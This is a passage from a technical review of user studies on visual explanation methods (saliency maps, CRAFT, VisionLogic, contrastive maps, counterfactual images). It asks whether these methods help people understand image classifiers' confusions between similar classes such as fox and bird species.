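People may be able to identify the model's choice without knowing what made one species look like another, because the map for that choice may simply look stronger or tidier than the others. Relying on this cue would also explain the result of the distinction task, since the most convincing map belongs to the correct class only when the model is right.

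BagNet always chooses the class whose heatmap has the most activation, so people only had to find the reddest of four heatmaps. On birds, they picked the right one 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps for the leading classes look similar to the human eye. This supports the argument that maps for competing classes can be hard to tell apart even when they reflect the model accurately.

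Better localisation may not help people judge a model's errors, because a map can mark the whole bird accurately without singling out the feature that separates two species. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and how well the Grad-CAM map matched the object's position. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.22 between similar measures of localisation and people's accuracy.

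Müller and colleagues describe an experiment by Rong and colleagues in which people classified close-up photographs of two very similar bird species while the researchers tracked their eyes. People's gaze matched the distinguishing feature more closely than attribution maps did. A network also needed less of the picture to classify it well when people's eye movements determined which part was visible. For some similar classes, attribution maps may therefore not mark the most useful location.

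Prototypes show what a region resembles as well as where it is, but this only helps if people can see the resemblance. ProtoTree's similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with people's own similarity ratings. People still valued explanations, and on average would switch to a model without them only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, depending on how risky the task was.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

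Some recent user studies of saliency maps use tasks that hardly require people to distinguish similar classes. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 people maps of photographs that each contained at least two different objects, and asked which class the model was focusing on. Location can be enough to answer that, since a dog and a bicycle, for example, occupy different parts of the picture. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 people to identify objects and choose the clearest heatmap, after replacing ImageNet's specific labels with broad, familiar categories. This would probably turn both kit foxes and red foxes into "foxes".

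*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) separates contrastive maps from single-class maps and criticises existing evaluations for not testing whether an explanation distinguishes between classes.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested people on similar classes, but without saliency maps. Participants had to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Three groups had help from a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts whether the picture shows features such as a striped chest or a white throat, and then bases its label only on those features. One group saw just the label, another also saw the features, and a third could change the features and see how the label changed. A fourth group had no help.

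From this study and a similar one on fraudulent emails, Bogani and colleagues conclude that these models can make people more accurate than they are with a label alone. The benefit depended on the task seeming difficult, the features being easy to identify, and people actively changing them. People who choose to change the features may be more careful anyway, so the changes themselves may not explain the improvement. Accuracy again meant naming the right class, so a gain would not prove that people understood the model's errors.

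There is less evidence on vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) added an interpretable classifier to DINOv2, a vision transformer that had already learned general visual features. The classifier gives each bird species five features from a shared list of 50 and sums them to get the species' score.

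Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features. If $f_{24}$ is the feature that only Brewer's blackbird has, and $f_r$ the one that only the rusty blackbird has, the shared features cancel:

$$S_{\text{Brewer's}} - S_{\text{rusty}} = f_{24} - f_r$$

Feature 24 highlights the beak, which ornithologists also use to separate the two species. Someone asking why the model chose one blackbird over the other has only two features to examine, instead of a single map that mixes all the evidence. They would still have to work out what about the beak matters. Patches in a transformer also share information, so a bright patch over the beak may partly reflect the rest of the bird.

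Zimmermann and colleagues evaluated the explanations with automatic measures, such as how much of the highlighting falls on the bird. To test whether the two features help people understand a confusion, researchers could show the features to one group and ordinary saliency maps to another, then ask both groups to predict which new blackbirds the model will get wrong and explain why.

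## Explanations that show what differs between two classes

If saliency maps fail on the foxes because they don't show what the classifier detected, explanations that do should help. Some show example crops of the patterns a classifier uses. Others subtract one class's evidence from another's, or alter the picture until the classifier's answer changes. Many explain the classifier better than a saliency map does. But none of the three concept-based methods tried on the foxes clearly helped people predict the classifier's answers. The clearest gain on look-alike classes was on artificial animals made of blocks.

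### How CRAFT finds concepts

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for showing both where a classifier's evidence lies and what it is. The method starts with all the images that the classifier assigns to one class, including the misclassified ones, because leaving those out could hide biases and errors.

CRAFT takes crops from these images, enlarges each crop to the full input size and records the classifier's internal activations. An earlier method, ACE, cuts out irregular segments instead and fills the space around them with a flat colour, which can affect the activations. Crops avoid this problem, and modern classifiers often train on crops.

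With $n$ crops and $p$ channels, the activations form a table $A$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. CRAFT approximates it as the product of two smaller tables without negative entries:

$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, a fixed mixture of channels. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. A crop from a wolf photograph might contain 0.9 of a concept that looks like snow and 0.3 of one that looks like fur. Because no entry in either matrix is negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to recognise. CRAFT shows people the crops that contain the most of a concept, and they have to work out what those crops have in common.

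When the crops for a concept look like a jumble, CRAFT can take the 10% of crops that contain the most of the concept and repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer, where the concept may separate into simpler ones.

The next step estimates how much each concept matters. CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept $i$ by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1 and records how the classifier's output $Y$ varies. The importance of the concept is its total Sobol index:

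$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

$M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers for all the other concepts, so the index is the share of the variation that remains when only concept $i$ varies. If the output were $3M_1 + M_2$, the first concept would have an index of 0.9 and the second 0.1.

Finally, CRAFT computes a separate saliency map for each concept. Grad-CAM adds all the channels together, so narrow and broad ears could produce the same value in the invented fox example. Separate concept maps could distinguish them.

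The paper opens with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50 classifier labelled "shovel". An ordinary saliency map highlights part of the picture but doesn't explain the label. CRAFT is much more informative because it finds two influential concepts, which the researchers describe as dirt and the ski trousers that people wear to clear snow. These names are the researchers' own reading of the crops, though. The example is also a mistake that nobody would make by eye.

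Fel and colleagues also checked whether people could recognise the concepts. They showed 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people five crops and asked them to find the one that came from a different concept in the same class. The experts were right 70% of the time and the others 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. With simpler concepts from an earlier layer, the experts scored 75% and the others 67%, although the experts' improvement could be chance. People can therefore see that the crops belong together, but this doesn't show that they can use the concepts to understand an error.

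### CRAFT and ACE on the foxes

Fel and colleagues tested whether concepts help people predict a classifier's output, using the Utility test from the 2022 experiment. One group saw the crops and the concept maps, and another saw only the crops. The last row of the table gives the best score among the six attribution methods on each task.

| Explanation | Huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
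| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, crops and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Best attribution method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

On the huskies, people given the full version of CRAFT predicted 94% of the answers correctly, so their score of 1.53 is close to the maximum of 1.62. The crops alone did slightly better than Grad-CAM, and adding the maps helped further. Knowing both what a pattern is and where it occurs therefore seems better than knowing only one, at least for a shortcut.

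The advantage almost disappears on the leaves, where people were right 86% of the time with CRAFT and 85% with SmoothGrad. That gap is far too small to show that concepts were better than a detailed map.

On the foxes, people with CRAFT were right 52% of the time and those with ACE 47%, compared with 60% for people without explanations. If the groups were about as large as in 2022, drops of 8 and 13 points are unlikely to be due to chance. People may have done worse because crops of typical fox features encouraged them to identify the species instead of predicting the classifier's output, a strategy that scores 50% on this test.

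The figures for people without explanations are the same as in the 2022 experiment, which suggests that Fel and colleagues compared their participants with people from the earlier study. The two groups may have differed in more than whether they saw explanations, but those differences would have to be large to have hidden a clear benefit in the fox result.

The result counts against the simplest explanation for why saliency maps fail, which is that people only need to see what the classifier found. People may also need to be shown what differs between the two classes. CRAFT doesn't show this, because it finds the patterns that matter for one class at a time. If a fox's ear matters for both "red fox" and "kit fox", people see two sets of ears and still have to spot the difference themselves.

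### VisionLogic's explanations

VisionLogic, the method that Geng and colleagues tested on foxes, starts with the features that feed the classifier's last layer. If feature $j$ has value $z_j$ and weight $W_{cj}$ for class $c$, it contributes $W_{cj}z_j$ to that class's logit. The method ranks the features by their contribution to the predicted class, then adds each feature's contributions to all the logits, one feature at a time, until the predicted class has the highest logit.

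VisionLogic next looks for the part of the image that supports each chosen feature. It uses maps of the feature to find candidate regions, blurs those regions, and checks whether the feature's value falls below a threshold. If it does, VisionLogic draws boxes around the regions. This is a more direct test than highlighting a region, because it changes the image and measures the effect.

Ranking features by their contribution to the predicted class can leave out most of what separates it from a similar class. Suppose a feature for fox ears adds 5.0 to "red fox" and 4.8 to "kit fox", while a feature for reddish fur adds 1.0 and 0.2. The method picks the ears first because they contribute most to "red fox", and it stops there because they are enough to put "red fox" ahead. The explanation would reproduce the answer but omit the fur, which accounts for 0.8 of the total lead of 1.0.

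This may happen in practice, because one feature was typically enough to reproduce an answer from ResNet-50. Geng and colleagues found a feature that responded to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular. A person who knew that a classifier used this feature would still not know what about the ear matters.

The boxes are also large. In a check on 100 images, the regions that VisionLogic accepted for ResNet-50 typically covered 46% of the picture. Blurring these regions switched off 90% of the features, but a search that placed rectangles of similar size at random switched off 81%. So for this network, a box is only modest evidence that one particular part of the image mattered.

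### A second test on foxes

Geng and colleagues recruited 531 people for their version of the Utility test, and 465 passed the screening. These are the scores:

| Explanation | Huskies | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Control map | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

VisionLogic did significantly better than every other condition on the huskies. On the otters and beavers it beat ACE and CRAFT, but its advantage over no explanation was not significant (p = 0.156). People who saw VisionLogic's explanations for the otters and beavers were right 98% of the time, so there was almost no room for a better result.

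CRAFT's Utility score on the huskies fell from 1.53 in its developers' study to 0.89 in this one, and participants' accuracy fell from 94% to 61%. A change this large makes it hard to treat a Utility score as a fixed property of a method.

The way the explanations looked may be responsible. Geng and colleagues showed ACE, CRAFT and VisionLogic explanations with boxes so that differences in presentation would not favour one method. But CRAFT's crops worked well by themselves in the earlier study. If the boxes replaced them, people lost the part of the explanation that shows what a concept is. The photographs also differed between the studies. In both studies, the researchers' own method did best on the huskies, so a test by people who developed none of the methods would be useful.

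The fox result is the most relevant here but also the hardest to interpret. People without explanations were already right about 86% of the time, so the highest possible Utility was 1.17, down from 1.67 in 2022.

Geng and colleagues describe their recruitment, sessions and statistical tests in detail, but they don't say how they chose the fox photographs or how many of the classifier's answers were wrong. If one answer in seven was wrong, someone who recognised every fox and assumed the classifier was always right would score 86%, the same as the average without explanations. This match may be a coincidence, but it shows how people could do well on the new test by recognising foxes, without knowing anything about the classifier. An explanation that helped them understand its errors could then raise their score by at most 14 percentage points.

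The 35 people who had VisionLogic were about 2 points less accurate than the 35 who had no explanations. The group sizes and spreads in the paper imply a margin of error of roughly 5 points, so VisionLogic probably didn't raise accuracy by more than about 3 points. But if only one answer in seven was wrong, a 3-point gain could mean that people had learned to predict a fifth of the errors. The developers' study of CRAFT is better evidence on this question because half of the classifier's answers there were wrong.

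### Subtracting the evidence for other classes

Contrastive maps compare the classes directly. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *Why Not Other Classes?* that people who ask why a picture belongs to one class usually want to know why it belongs to that class instead of another. A map for a single logit can't show this, because the same pixels may support both classes.

Adding the same amount to a pixel's weight for every class doesn't change the probabilities, but it makes the pixel brighter in each class's map. Subtracting one class's map from another's removes this shared brightness.

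With more than two classes, Wang and Wang weight the competitors by how close they came to winning. If $M_t$ is the map for class $t$ and $S_s$ is the logit of another class $s$, the contrastive map is

$$M_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s M_s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{S_s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{S_k}}$$

If the probabilities are 60% for "red fox", 38% for "kit fox" and 2% for everything else, "kit fox" has a weight of 0.38/0.40, or 0.95, so the result is almost the difference between the two fox maps.

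For gradient maps, the method needs no extra machinery. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

$$\nabla P_t = P_t(1-P_t)\Big(\nabla S_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla S_s\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the contrastive map. Software can therefore produce it by starting from the class's probability instead of its logit. This also works for Grad-CAM if the software keeps the negative values, which show the evidence for the other classes.

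In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a classifier gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a 73% probability of being a northern fulmar, a similar bird, and only a 22% probability of being the correct species. Wang and Wang blurred the areas that counted against "albatross" in its Grad-CAM map. This should have raised the probability of "albatross", but it fell below 5%. When they chose the areas with the contrastive map instead, the probability rose to about 84%.

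*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated the test on photographs of 200 bird species. It used only photographs where the classifier gave its second choice a probability above 10%. The table shows the average share of the top two classes' combined probability after blurring the areas that counted against the class in the left column.

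| Class explained | Before blurring | Grad-CAM | Contrastive Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 71% | 75% | 86% |
| Second choice | 29% | 46% | 76% |

The contrastive maps are clearly better at finding the pixels that shift the classifier's prediction between two similar birds. But these results only measure how the classifier responds, so they don't show whether the maps improve a person's understanding.

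Eriksson and colleagues reproduced the numbers but not the appearance of the maps. Their maps had much larger negative areas, presumably because they had to guess how Wang and Wang turned values into colours. This matters because people see the colours, not the numbers. In one of the reproduced maps, the evidence for the top class included a few spots in the background, so a contrastive map may also help someone find a shortcut.

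Earlier work had already made some maps depend more on the class. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) showed that ordinary LRP gave almost the same map for "zebra" and "African elephant" in a photograph of both animals, while a contrastive version marked only the animal whose class was being explained. Better localisation was enough here because the animals stood in different places. It would not show what distinguishes two fox species when the evidence for both is in the same ear.

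Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, included people when they evaluated another contrastive method. Participants reported more confidence with its maps than with standard ones. They may have understood the classifier better, or they may have trusted a persuasive picture too much.

### Replacing one bird's features with another's

A counterfactual image shows how a picture would have to change for the classifier to assign it to another class. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) build one from two real photographs, a query and a distractor, that the classifier assigns to different classes.

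Their method works on the grid of features from the last convolutional layer. If $f(I)$ holds the features of the query and $f(I')$ those of the distractor, the altered features are

$$f(I^*) = (1-a) \circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')$$

The matrix $P$ rearranges the distractor's cells, and $a$ is 1 for each cell that the method replaces and 0 elsewhere. On a 7 × 7 grid, there are 49 × 49, or 2,401, ways to replace one cell of the query with one from the distractor. The method tries them all, keeps the replacement that most increases the probability of the distractor's class, and repeats this until the classifier's prediction changes.

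The resulting explanation is a pair of regions. For a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, the regions were the two birds' beaks, which suggests that the classifier would be more likely to predict "cormorant" if the auklet had the cormorant's beak. A person can compare the two beaks directly, whereas a saliency map marks only one.

Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to misclassified images. A classifier labelled a red-winged blackbird "bronzed cowbird", probably because the red spot on its wing was hard to see. The method copied a red spot from a clearer photograph of a blackbird. This is close to an ideal explanation of the error, since it identifies a visible feature whose absence may have caused it.

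Other examples were less clear. The method sometimes replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs, and the two regions showed the same labelled body part only 20% of the time. For similar species, changing the classifier's answer took 5.3 replacements on average, but the paper's bird examples show only the first. A person who sees one pair of beaks may therefore overestimate how much the beak affected the answer.

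The researchers then used the explanations to teach people to tell bird species apart. In each session, a student of machine learning practised on nine training photographs of two species, then classified five more from memory. After a wrong answer in training, the student saw the counterfactual regions in some sessions, saw a Grad-CAM map in others, and in the rest was only told that the answer was wrong. Average accuracy on the test photographs was 78.8% with counterfactuals, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 71.1% with neither.

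These differences are weak evidence because only 26 students took part. Researchers usually require a confidence level of 95%, but the advantage over no explanation reached 87% and the advantage over Grad-CAM only 51%. Nine people without a background in machine learning also improved with counterfactuals, from 61.7% to 72.4%, but this group was even smaller.

Later studies refined this teaching test. *SCOUT* (2020) tested students before the lesson, when they all answered "Don't know", and restricted what they could see so that they had to learn from the marked regions. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) compared swaps of matching body parts with Goyal and colleagues' unrestricted swaps, and concluded that matching the parts was important for teaching.

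All three studies measured whether people could name the right bird. A student who has learned that red-winged blackbirds have a red spot can name the bird without knowing when the classifier will miss the spot. To measure whether the same students understand the classifier's confusion, researchers would have to ask them to predict which blackbirds the classifier will call cowbirds.

### Generated counterfactual images

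A generative model can also redraw the whole image instead of swapping parts. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, argue that this suits medical images, where the relevant information is often a texture or structure. Unlike highlighting, which shows only where a texture is, an altered image can show how the texture would have to change for the classifier to choose the other class.

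*Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes generated images of the retina that ophthalmologists could hardly tell from real ones. A realistic image might help a doctor see what a classifier responds to. But it might also contain changes that look medically plausible and have little to do with the classifier's answer, and a test of realism can't detect this.

### Two4Two: artificial animals with known answers

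Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested directly whether people learn what a classifier uses. They built Two4Two, a dataset of two kinds of animal, each made of eight blocks. "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inwards, and "Stretchy" has that pair moved outwards. In borderline animals this pair is in almost the same position, so the two classes look alike.

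The researchers made colour useful in these borderline cases, where Peekies were more often blue and Stretchies more often red. Block shape was also linked to the class, but only when the legs already made the answer clear. After training a classifier, they changed each attribute separately to measure its effect on the answer. Leg position mattered most, followed by colour and then block shape. Changing the background or posture sometimes changed the answer, but in no consistent direction, so they counted both as irrelevant.

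They produced counterfactual images with an invertible network, which can turn its internal features $z = \varphi(x)$ back into an image. The classifier's logit is $w^\top z + b$, so moving the features along $w$ changes it by a known amount:

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w), \qquad \Delta S = \alpha\, w^\top w$$

One group saw rows of images in which an animal gradually turned from Peeky into Stretchy. A second group saw concept-based explanations that highlighted regions in example images. A third saw a grid of 50 ordinary images, sorted by the classifier's certainty, without explanations. All three groups then judged whether each attribute was relevant to the classifier.

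The table gives the percentage of correct judgements among the 192 people whose answers the researchers kept.

| Attribute | Relevant? | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | No | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | No | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
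| All | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Overall, the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid (p = 0.441). A simple display of inputs and answers can therefore work as well as a sophisticated explanation, and without such a comparison, researchers may attribute to the explanation what people learned from the examples.

The result for colour is more encouraging, as 82% of people who saw counterfactuals recognised that colour mattered, compared with 59% of those who saw the grid (p = 0.033 after correction). This is probably the best measured sign that showing what changes can help with similar classes, because colour was most useful to the classifier when the legs were ambiguous. Many people dismissed colour because they had seen blue animals in both classes. A row showing one animal change colour as the classifier's answer changes makes the tendency easier to see. However, the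 researchers had not preregistered the comparison for each attribute.

The counterfactuals also changed the background slightly. A second network measured this change at about a tenth of the change in body colour, but 12 participants noticed it and wrongly concluded that the classifier used the background. A counterfactual image needs to change only what the classifier uses, because even small unnecessary changes can mislead people.

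Participants who were shown concepts did worse than guessing on every attribute. The highlighted regions often covered the whole animal, so they didn't separate colour from shape or leg position, a problem one participant complained about. Although the method was concept-based, it had the same weakness as a saliency map when several features share a location. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the classifier's output, so concepts that correlated more strongly might have led to better results.

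The study had no group that saw ordinary saliency maps, and its questions were about which attributes mattered overall, not why the classifier got a particular animal wrong. The animals were new to all participants and had only a few attributes, which people could name from the start. People looking at real foxes aren't given a list of attributes that includes ear width.

### Matching parts and naming features

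Some explanations pair part of a photograph with similar parts of training photographs. For a fox, an explanation might show its ear beside the ears of foxes from several training photographs, so that people compare ears instead of searching whole animals. This could work better than showing the nearest training examples, which led people to accept more wrong labels for dogs. People still have to notice the difference between the ears, however. In the HIVE experiments, people who saw matched prototypes of birds believed more than half of the wrong predictions.

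Interactive versions let people choose which parts the classifier compares. But if the classifier only reorders a list of likely species, choosing different parts can't add a species that is missing from it, so people can't learn about that kind of error by experimenting.

Words could solve part of the problem, because "narrow ears" identifies a feature that a bright patch on a saliency map does not. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies explanations that list named features with numbers. For a photograph of a bedroom, one explanation began with +4.2 for a bed and −1.5 for a coffee table, followed by 35 more terms. The negative terms hint at why the classifier did not choose a different kind of room.

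In experiments with 125 people, participants who saw eight named features predicted the classifier's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for participants who saw example images, but accuracy varied so much between people that the researchers saw little or no advantage. Longer lists were harder to use. People recognised 72% of the named features in an image when the list had 8 features, but 57% when it had 32.

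The names also depend on the labelled pictures that the method uses to find them. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons of one network with two different image collections, and 60 of them received very different names. One neuron was named "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. With a collection that has no label for ear width, the method could not name ear width as the reason for classifying a picture as a fox, even if the classifier relied only on ear width.
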